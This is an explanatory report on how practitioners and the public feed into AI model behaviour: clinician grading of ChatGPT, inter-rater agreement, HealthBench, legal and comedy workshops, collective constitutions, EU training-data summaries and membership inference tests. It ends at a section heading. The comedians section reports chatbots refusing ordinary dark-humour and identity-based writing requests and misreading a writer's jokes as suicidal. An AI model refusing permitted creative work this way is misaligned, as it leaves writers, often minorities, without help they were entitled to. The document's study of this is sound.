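4. The organiser turns the reasons into a guide or a scoring sheet, and the practitioners check it.
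5. The developer trains the model on the practitioners' answers, or rewards it for answers that score well.
6. Practitioners grade answers from the old and new models to fresh questions, without knowing which model wrote which.

The last step has to be blind because people who have spent months improving a model may hope to find it improved. The questions also have to be new, because a model may do well on those it trained on and badly on similar ones.

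*WHBench* (2026), which tests models on women's health, scores answers on 23 criteria. Four to six clinicians first answered each question independently. An answer gains 6 points for meeting one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 point for bad formatting.

For example, a woman who gave birth ten days ago might ask which painkiller to take for a severe headache. The headache can be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure, so a doctor would want her checked that day. A further criterion, invented for this example, gives 3 points for naming a painkiller that is safe while breastfeeding. A tidy answer that names one but doesn't mention blood pressure scores 3 − 5 = −2. A messy answer that names one and also tells her to get checked scores 6 + 3 − 1 = 8.

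### OpenAI's work with 170 clinicians

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. They belonged to its Global Physician Network, nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists four roles, and each clinician had at least one. The roles were writing ideal answers to mental health prompts, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and advising on the general approach.

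OpenAI first mapped the possible harms and began to measure them, then asked outside experts to review its definitions. It also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired responses, which it used to train the model and track its performance.

Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious situations. OpenAI also published its own estimates from ordinary use and scores from an automated grader.

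| Subject | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o (clinicians) | Fewer non-compliant answers than the August GPT-5 (OpenAI's estimate) | Compliant answers to hard questions, August GPT-5 and new model (automated grader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 answers) | 65% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 answers) | 65% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 42% (507 answers) | About 80% | 50% and 97% |

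The clinicians' figures of 39% to 52% and OpenAI's of 65% to 80% aren't directly comparable. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while OpenAI compared it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. The clinicians graded deliberately difficult conversations, while OpenAI estimated results in ordinary use. OpenAI also counted every answer that did not fully comply with its guides, which may be a stricter test than whether a clinician judged an answer undesirable.

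The choice of older model for comparison could alone produce a gap this large. If GPT-4o gave 40 undesirable answers to 100 hard questions, the August GPT-5 gave 70 and the new model gave 24, the reduction would be 40% compared with GPT-4o and 66% compared with the August GPT-5. OpenAI published only the percentage reductions from the clinicians' grading, so outsiders can't tell how many undesirable answers remained.

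The automated scores probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, so even an unchanged model might do better on a second attempt. That could account for part of the rise from 27% to 92%, but not plausibly all of it. The updated model did slightly worse on a test of factual questions, answering 44% correctly instead of 46%. A panel of practitioners should ask to see the scores that fell as well as those that rose.

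The clinicians' grading is the more persuasive evidence, because people outside the company did it. However, OpenAI doesn't disclose in its announcement whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer, or whether it paid them. Some may have graded a model trained on answers they had written. None of these figures measures whether people in distress were better off afterwards.

### What 74% agreement means

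OpenAI also measured inter-rater agreement. Two experts judging the same answer reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI called this reliability "fair". Whether "fair" is accurate depends on how many answers were bad, because two people who approve of nearly everything will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

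kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table uses 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, and assumes that two clinicians each judge the same 100 answers and reject the same number.

| | Each rejects half | Each rejects a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
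| Kappa | 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48 | 0.06 / 0.32 = 0.19 |
| Answers one clinician rejects that the other also rejects | 37 of 50 | 7 of 20 |

In the right-hand column, the clinicians agree on 74 answers, but they both accept 67 of those. When one rejects an answer, the other usually doesn't. A developer would therefore train its model to avoid quite different answers depending on whose rejections it used.

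OpenAI didn't publish the share of answers its clinicians rejected, so outsiders can't calculate the real kappa. The share may be closer to a half than a fifth because the questions were hard. Kappa can also be low when graders agree on most answers. If two clinicians each reject 2 answers out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96 answers but their kappa is about −0.02. A useful report therefore gives the raw agreement, the share rejected and kappa together.

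### HealthBench and its automated grader

OpenAI had already used physicians' judgments on a larger scale in HealthBench, a public test of health answers that it released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The model GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria, so developers can test every new model cheaply without further work from the physicians.

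The automated grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, which is not very well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases and judged the criterion met 77% of the time. These figures give a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. They split on 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out facts that someone could have supplied, compared with about 13% both where nothing was uncertain and where medicine itself had no clear answer. An organiser can reduce disagreement somewhat by adding facts to the cases, though missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Real users also leave facts out, so a test without such questions would be less realistic.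 It may be better to keep them and ask practitioners when the model should request more information.

Because the criteria are public, other people can use them on products that OpenAI doesn't control. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of them to 3,474 AI-written summaries in Google's search results. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no clear rationale for weighting one criterion above another, and because nothing formally links the criteria to medical evidence. It proposes generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines instead. That would make each criterion easier to justify but give practising doctors less of a say.

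Models now score higher than doctors on these tests. OpenAI reported this for HealthBench in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In April 2026, it reported that GPT-5.4 had beaten doctors with unlimited time and web access on a newer test, *HealthBench Professional*, even though OpenAI had picked cases partly because they were difficult for its own models. Length may explain some of the gap. The clinicians' answers in *WHBench* averaged 94 words, while models' answers typically run 200 to 500, and scoring that gives points for each relevant fact tends to favour longer answers. Still, these results suggest that doctors may now contribute more by judging answers than by writing ideal ones.

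### Three psychiatrists with three standards

More facts and better training don't always produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four models. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated each answer on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it. Real differences between the answers accounted for an estimated 9% to 30% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the scale, while 40% is a common minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where a bad answer is usually less dangerous.

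In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent standard. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would discourage people from seeking help. The third cared most about cultural context and wanted the model to state that it was an AI, not a professional.

Few answers included that statement, so the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for how well they explained the model's limits. The first was satisfied if the model suggested professional help and didn't claim to be offering therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the first gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, and a developer that trained on the average would be aiming at a standard that no psychiatrist had proposed.

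Simpler scales wouldn't solve this. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) treats ratings of 1 and 2 as inadequate and anything higher as adequate, which would still put a 2 and a 4 on opposite sides.

Jafari and colleagues chose only three psychiatrists, with different backgrounds, so their study can't show how common such conflicts are. But hiring 300 more wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must state that it is an AI. Somebody has to decide that openly, make the decision a rule, and record who objected. Practitioners could then check fairly easily whether an answer follows the rule.

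### Lawyers and the limits of legal advice

For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held seven online workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts: 12 attorneys, four law teachers, three law students and a researcher. The organisers supplied 33 cases, taken from a Reddit forum for legal questions and from the experience of a lawyer on their team. They also supplied seven ways for a chatbot to respond, ranging from refusing or showing a content warning to recommending what the user should do.

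Each expert saw 20 of the cases and chose two to four. For each one, they picked or wrote a suitable response and noted what had influenced their choice. The group then discussed its choices for about half an hour. Most experts preferred responses that gave information without a verdict. Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose a response that recommended an action.

For example, several experts would let a model tell a user that drink-driving is illegal in Washington State, but not tell a man who fell asleep in the driver's seat of his parked car whether he had broken that law. Many American states forbid unlicensed people from giving legal advice, and applying the law to one person's facts may count as advice. Some experts preferred the model to ask follow-up questions, much as a lawyer does at a first meeting.

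Cheong and colleagues grouped 25 considerations into a framework with four parts:

- **The user**, including location, legal knowledge, intentions and access to a lawyer.
- **The question**, including the facts, the area of law and the kind of answer the user wants.
- **The AI system**, including its accuracy, bias and confidentiality. A court could order a company to hand over a user's chats, for instance.
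- **The effects** on the user and on other people.

Cheong and colleagues' framework lists what a developer should consider but leaves open how each consideration should change an answer. For example, if a user can't afford a lawyer, a detailed answer may be the only help she gets, but nobody will catch its mistakes. The experts reached only limited consensus on how to respond.

The choice of participants probably affected the result. Experts who used AI more often were more willing to accept detailed, personal answers, so a panel of frequent users would have recommended a chatbot that gives more of them. No clients took part. Lawyers know the risks of bad advice, but they also have a stake in how much legal help people can get without them.

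OpenAI funded the project with one of ten $100,000 grants. It limited the grants to questions about model behaviour and did not make the results binding, "at least for now" (*Democratic inputs to AI*). In January 2024 it announced a new team to run pilots with the grantees' prototypes (*Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). Neither that announcement nor the workshop paper reports that any developer had adopted the lawyers' framework.

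### Comedians who objected to the safety rules

Unlike the lawyers, who worked from cases that other people had chosen, comedians in a Google DeepMind study brought their own material and ended up criticising the safety rules themselves. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, ran three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians, half at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe and half online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in surveys and joined a group discussion.

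The comedians gave the models an average of 54.6 out of 100 for creative support, on a scale where 50 counts as mediocre. Many found the jokes bland, but they were more troubled by what the models refused to write. One comedian asked for a monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while another participant easily got one from the perspective of a white man. The model treated one writer's dark comedy as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped helping.

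Participants described these refusals as censorship that affected minorities most, because it stopped them from writing about their own lives. Scoring answers on inoffensiveness would have counted the same refusals as successes. The comedians could expose the problem because they chose what to ask.

Some wanted performers to control the filters. Mirowski and colleagues proposed that communities agree on their own norms and adapt models to them, so that no single standard has to apply to everyone.

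The effect of a joke depends on who tells it and to whom. A model can't check that its user belongs to the group in the joke, and the people the joke is about did not take part in the workshops. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledged that leaving harm prevention to a small community has risks. One comedian also expected AI-written jokes of this kind to be offensive, since the model belongs to no group. The study makes a good case for a setting that performers can switch on, but a weaker one for changing the default for all users.

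Every participant already used AI at work. Comedians who reject it might have asked for something else, such as a model not trained on their routines. The organisers told participants that they wanted the industry to listen and change, but the study records no commitment from Google to do so.

### Who chose, who was paid and who decided

| Project | Who chose the cases | Payment to practitioners | Who decided what to do with the results |
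|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clinicians | OpenAI | Not stated in the announcement | OpenAI |
| Legal workshops | Researchers, including a lawyer | $100 gift card for about an hour | Researchers wrote the framework; developers could ignore it |
| Comedians | The comedians | £300 for three hours | Google |

The payments were respectable for the time involved, but none of the practitioners could require a developer to act. OpenAI states this limit in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, its description of a council of outside specialists it set up in 2025: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The council has had some influence on details, helping to set priorities for parental controls and for alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*.

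In January 2026 the council's members unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the controls. OpenAI's age check was also mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. By March the company had postponed the launch indefinitely but still intended to go ahead. The faulty age check may have caused the delay as much as the advice did, so we can't tell whether the council changed the decision, even though its members were unanimous and OpenAI had picked them itself.

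Practitioners who can't get a veto could still ask, before they start work, for the right to add their own cases and for a written reason whenever the company overrules them.

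## Turning collected views into written rules for a model

A handful of clinicians can write a guide to answering someone in a crisis, but when a thousand people give their opinions, somebody has to decide which of them become rules and how to word them. Developers have documented two trials of this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a model on principles that Americans had proposed and voted for. In 2025 OpenAI compared the preferences of people in 19 countries with its Model Spec. Both trials asked the general public, so a profession can use their methods but would need to collect its own members' views.

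### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

For the 2023 trial described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race because the company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

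The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before writing one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements because people in earlier pilots had often proposed things that were out of scope. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

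Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, insults, statements too garbled to understand, and demands that could not be met through a constitution. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

A poll of illustrators could lose its most popular demands, consent and payment, at this stage. Changing the wording of a constitution can't take drawings out of the training data or pay anyone, so a moderator with the same criteria would delete "The AI should not be trained on my work". An organiser should tell members beforehand that the vote covers only how the model responds, and take the other demands to the developer separately.

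### A rule that every group has to support

The researchers didn't simply keep the statements with the most votes. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and in this trial it found two. Each statement then gets a score, called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' levels of support:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

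A score of 1 means everyone in both groups agrees, and a score of 0 means nobody in at least one group does. Choosing "pass" lowers the score, because only "agree" counts as support. The median score was 0.70, and the lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723.

Suppose 1,000 illustrators vote, and 300 of them use AI while 700 refuse to. The figures in this table are invented, but the cut-off is real.

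| The model should... | Users who agree | Refusers who agree | All who agree | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label its pictures as AI-made | 88% | 96% | 94% | 0.84 | In |
| Refuse requests that name a living illustrator | 76% | 98% | 91% | 0.74 | In |
| Explain its refusals | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.71 | Out |
| Refuse to design book covers | 10% | 90% | 66% | 0.09 | Out |
| Help illustrators finish their own sketches | 95% | 42% | 58% | 0.40 | Out |

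Any group whose support for a statement falls below 72.3% blocks it, even if everyone else agrees. The users can therefore block a ban on AI book covers, and could still do so if there were only 50 of them. In a simple majority vote, the 700 refusers could have passed the ban over the objections of nearly all the users.

The rule is also stricter than it looks. With two equally supportive groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each, which is why the popular request for explanations fails. With three such groups, it would need about 90% in each. Splitting the refusers into two groups could therefore remove rules from the constitution even if nobody changed their vote.

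Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They chose this cut-off mainly for practical rather than democratic reasons. They wanted the two documents to be comparable, and thought a text of similar length was less likely to cause problems in training. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each, so chance partly determined which of those near the cut-off were included.

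The method works best for a profession on matters where its members mostly agree already. It gives the model no instruction on book covers, where members disagree, so the developer decides what the model does. An organiser who wants to influence a disputed question would do better to report both groups' votes than to drop the statement.

### From votes to two trained models

Three people independently merged statements that expressed the same idea, then settled their differences by consensus. They did this so an idea wouldn't count more just because several participants had thought of it. Then the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

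The wording suits Anthropic's training method, in which a model compares possible answers using the written principles and its choices serve as rewards. The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Few participation exercises have had such a well-controlled comparison, and only a developer could have run this one.

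The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, being easy to understand and adapting to people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
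| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 (±9) | 8 (±9) |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 (±9) | 22 (±9) |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, based on the choices of people who talked to two models at once and picked the better answer. Anthropic's constitution had a small advantage on harmlessness, with a 22-point lead that means winning about 53% of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant.

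The main benefit was in a test of social bias, which uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, including age, religion and nationality, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. That fits the constitution's emphasis on disability, but the team trained only one model on each text, so some of the difference could be chance. The public's model was also less biased than Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic was offering at the time, on six of the nine dimensions.

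On questions from American opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as a model told to be impartial might. People can want a chatbot to behave differently from how they would themselves.

It answered factual questions more readily. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts after reading both constitutions, to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

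None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution, and the researchers had no method for doing that. Illustrators who got a rule against imitation into a constitution would need their own test of imitation, because bias and mathematics tests would not detect a problem even if the model ignored the rule completely. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

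### Ranking four answers

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts instead of voting on principles. The company chose prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. About a third of participants lived in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

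Every prompt came with four answers. OpenAI generated three to represent different realistic opinions about how to respond, and a fourth with its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons, and scored each answer against OpenAI's criteria and some of their own.

To find out how the same answers would rank under the Model Spec, the company then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the answers by those rules alone. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time.

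Four answers make six pairs. If a participant ranks them A, B, C, D and the ranker orders them B, A, C, D, the two agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. Random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average. If OpenAI counted agreement this way, 80% is well above chance, but the participant and the ranker still disagree on one pair in five.

The figure does not show 80% approval of the Model Spec, because participants hadn't been asked to read the document and much of it is vague enough to support several rankings. OpenAI also points out that the ranker had already learned from data about human preferences. It may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Spec. The figure also doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives the answers people prefer.

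Agreement also varied by topic, which the average does not show. It was high on honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A profession with one narrow concern should ask for the agreement figure on that concern and the number of prompts behind it.

### Two ways of drafting a change

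In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording for the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and OpenAI selected proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The company tried giving the model conversations in large batches and one at a time, and the resulting proposals largely overlapped.

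In the other method, a researcher read the preferences and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher noticed from one conversation that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. But OpenAI wants to consult more people, and a researcher can't read the reasons of a million people.

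Participants didn't see the final proposals from either method. Suppose an illustrator's top-ranked answer declines to copy a living artist and offers to explain the artist's technique instead. She may have liked the refusal, the offer or the polite tone. A model given many such rankings might draft a rule against copying any artist, living or dead. The rule could raise the agreement score, and she would have no chance to object that art students learn by copying Rembrandt.

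OpenAI acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what participants meant, and that it would need to ask them about the proposed change and its effects to find out. It had already recruited about 1,000 people, so a second round on a dozen proposals would have been fairly cheap. Anthropic's participants had at least voted on sentences close to the ones the researchers used.

### What happened to the proposals

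OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals alongside the company's safety policy and product plans. They adopted some, deferred others and set some aside on principle or because they weren't practical. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published two months later shows roughly which proposals were adopted, deferred or set aside.

| Subject | What the study found | Wording in October 2025 | Probable outcome |
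|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect signs of suicidal intent | People would want the model to notice | Respond supportively even if the user hasn't stated an intent | Adopted |
| Criticism of pseudoscience | People and the ranker often differed | An example approves a paragraph against "conversion therapy" | Adopted |
| Erotica | People and the ranker often differed | Still restricted, while OpenAI explores access for adults | Deferred |
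| Political persuasion aimed at particular people or groups | People and the ranker often differed on political content | Still forbidden | Refused |

The last column is an inference. These passages don't mention the study, and OpenAI may have written some of them for other reasons, such as its work with clinicians in the same months.

The two proposals that probably failed concerned erotic stories and campaign letters. A participant judging one of these sees only that conversation, while OpenAI has to consider what happens when millions of people can request them. The company noted that people had ranked erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the model, and its wellbeing council later raised those concerns against "adult mode". Such wider effects are a good reason to overrule a ranking, but a company can also use them to set aside any result it dislikes, even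 if it never asked participants about them.

The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to guidelines that a user can change just by implying a preference. OpenAI warned that public input was less likely to change higher-level rules. The October 2025 version puts the rule on respecting creators at root level, which prevents users from overriding it but also makes it harder for illustrators to get the wording changed.

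### Creators and the 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, which could have undone some of these changes. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI left its red lines unchanged and kept essentially the same order of authority. It deleted much of the "style guidance", but this concerned the model's own manner, such as being curious, not the imitation of artists.

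The 2025 changes therefore probably survived in substance. Individual sentences are less certain to have survived unchanged, since Mowshowitz also describes many small edits and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI adjusted some default behaviours. OpenAI moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of the model's actions, from root level to a level where users can override it. An association that relies on the creators' rule should check its wording and level in the current text before quoting it to the company.

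None of the five values in the new version mentions creators. The closest is probably care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by what the model does. An illustrator could reasonably argue that she is affected when a user asks for a picture in her style, but the user can argue that the model's first duty is to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation.

Writers had already won a more specific restriction, apparently without a survey or a vote. In July 2026 ChatGPT began refusing to write in the exact style of famous authors. *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT declined to imitate Stephen King and instead offered an original scene of "small-town dread". This restriction goes further than the creators' rule of October 2025, which left style unsettled.

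OpenAI made the change quietly while defending several copyright lawsuits, which are a more likely cause than public consultation. Because it didn't announce a rule, the scope was unclear. Keverenge describes the refusals as covering living authors, while Moon (2026), in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, reports that they covered dead ones too. Authors can't hold a company to a rule whose terms they have to guess, and the company could drop the rule without notice.

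### What a profession could borrow

Of the projects with professionals described so far, the legal workshops came closest to these trials, but the experts didn't vote on rules and the researchers didn't train a model on the result. A professional association could go further without a developer's help, at least until the training stage.

Take an association of 400 illustrators, 60 of whom use AI. It could proceed like this:

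1. Members propose statements about how an image generator should respond, and vote on them. The organiser fixes the groups and the cut-off before anyone votes.
2. Two or three members merge the successful statements into draft rules.
3. Members rank sample answers to about 50 difficult requests. A general-purpose model ranks the same answers by the draft rules.
4. Where the two rankings differ, the drafters find out whether the rule is badly worded or members didn't mean what they voted for.
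5. Members vote on the final text, with examples of what a model would do under it.

If members of a small group vote on only some of the statements, each statement may get too few votes to measure support reliably. If each of the 60 AI users votes on 38 of 100 statements, about 23 of them will vote on any one statement. With 85% support among those 23, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, enough to put a statement well above or well below the cut-off. It would be better to ask all 60 to vote on every statement.

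The third step copies OpenAI's ranker, and an association could run it in an afternoon. It can show that a rule is ambiguous before a developer trains a model on it, but not that the trained model would follow it. The difficult requests may also be useful to the developer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. Working illustrators know where homage turns into copying, and could supply cases on which they disagree.

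The scoring rule could also give clients a say, if the organiser treats them as a group instead of letting software find the groups. Suppose 85% of lawyers want a model to refuse to draft letters to landlords, but only 20% of tenants agree. The proposal scores 0.17 and fails. If 95% of lawyers and 90% of tenants want the model to warn users about court deadlines, that proposal scores 0.86, and the lawyers can take it to a developer with their clients' support.

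## Checking that promises are kept and made a difference

A developer that accepts the lawyers' rule on court deadlines can announce its decision the same day, but the lawyers still have to find out whether its model follows the rule. They may also want to know whether the developer would have made the change without them. To answer that, somebody has to start keeping records before the lawyers make their demand.

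### What each check can prove

| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | What the developer has publicly stated about its sources | Whether it used a particular work | Anyone, if the summary exists |
| Statistical test | That a model finds a work familiar | Whether it saw that work or a similar one | Researchers who can see the model's word probabilities |
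| Planted text | That a model learned from the pages carrying it | Whether a model with no trace of it used them too | An owner who planted it before the crawler came |
| Trial requests | How often requests like those tested get a forbidden result | Other requests and later versions | Anyone with an account |
| Disclosure in a lawsuit | What the company's own records show | Whatever the court seals or a settlement cuts short | A party to the case |
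| Contract audit | Whether the records match the contract | Records the auditor never sees | A licensor with an audit clause |

As earlier sections described, website owners can also check their server logs to see whether a crawler obeyed robots.txt, and an arbitrator can rule on whether an employer broke a contract.

### The EU's training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the official template covers the model, its data sources, and how the developer handled opt-outs and illegal content. The sources include public datasets, private data, crawled websites, users'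 data and synthetic data.

The summaries give little detail. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from them, reports that they give the amount of data in broad bands, a cut-off date, and a yes or no for each type of source. The template requires less information about licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. An illustrator can therefore learn that a developer crawled the web, but usually not whether it crawled her site.

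Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, and in March Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The European Commission's AI Office could enforce the duty from 2 August. AI Accountability Lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries five days later in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and 80 by early December in *GPAI Training Transparency*. Enforcement probably explains much of the increase, though developers also released new models in those months.

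The lab had graded 64 of the 80. In its scheme, "usefulness" includes whether people can find, understand and act on the summary.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | C | D+ |
| Midjourney's image and video models | D | D+ |

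Only 11 of the 64 summaries scored B+ or better for usefulness. The lab could find no summary for another 46 models that it thought needed one. One of these was Sora 2, so the performers who contested its outputs can't look up even the general sources of its training data.

In August the lab reported that no developer had named the web domains it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most reported using Common Crawl but left out the version, which would have let site owners check whether their pages were in it. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Some left it unclear whether the developer had done what it described. Microsoft's, for example, said it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

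The grades measure what developers disclosed, but nobody can tell from the document alone whether the disclosures are true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that such disclosure rules often fall short of their aims, just as a nutrition label may not change what people eat.

The Commission can demand more information than it publishes. In August it asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It picked companies that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions, and it can fine violators up to 3% of annual turnover. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A professional association can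 use the complaint tool to report a missing summary. The whistleblower tool may matter more in the long run, since engineers know what they removed from a dataset.

### Testing whether a model learned from a work

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and these probabilities tend to be higher for the words in its training texts than for those in other texts. A "membership inference" test uses this difference to estimate whether a given work was in the training data.

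Average accuracy, the usual measure of such tests, can hide a large number of false accusations. Suppose a writers' association tests 10,000 books, of which a developer used 500. One test detects 60% of the books that were used and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, producing 300 correct accusations and 475 false ones. A stricter test detects only 10% but wrongly flags just 0.1%, producing 50 correct accusations and about 10 false ones. The association could use only the stricter test in public, even though it misses 450 of the books that were used.

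*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for judging tests this way, at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard, and the paper's own test was ten times as powerful. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presented an addition to existing tests that limits the expected share of accusations that are false. In the example, the share of accusations that are false is 61% for the first test and about 16% for the stricter one.

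All these figures depend on knowing how the model would have responded to a book if it hadn't been trained on it, and the tester can't retrain a commercial model without the book. Comparing the book with newer ones doesn't solve the problem, because they also differ in subject and language. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) concludes that most such tests can't give a sound false positive rate and so aren't proof.

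Membership inference tests also often flag items that were not in the training data but resemble items that were, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test to a judge, and the company replying with a list of similar items that the test wrongly flagged. An illustrator who has many imitators would face the same reply if she relied on such a test.

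A legal claim about training may fail early without proof that the training took place. Szpunar called the training questions in the Hungarian publisher's case against Google hypothetical because there was no such evidence. But he considered the questions about the chatbot's answers admissible, because Gemini had presumably used the publisher's articles to write those answers. Publishers may therefore find it easier to bring a case over what a product shows its users.

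### Planting text that reveals copying

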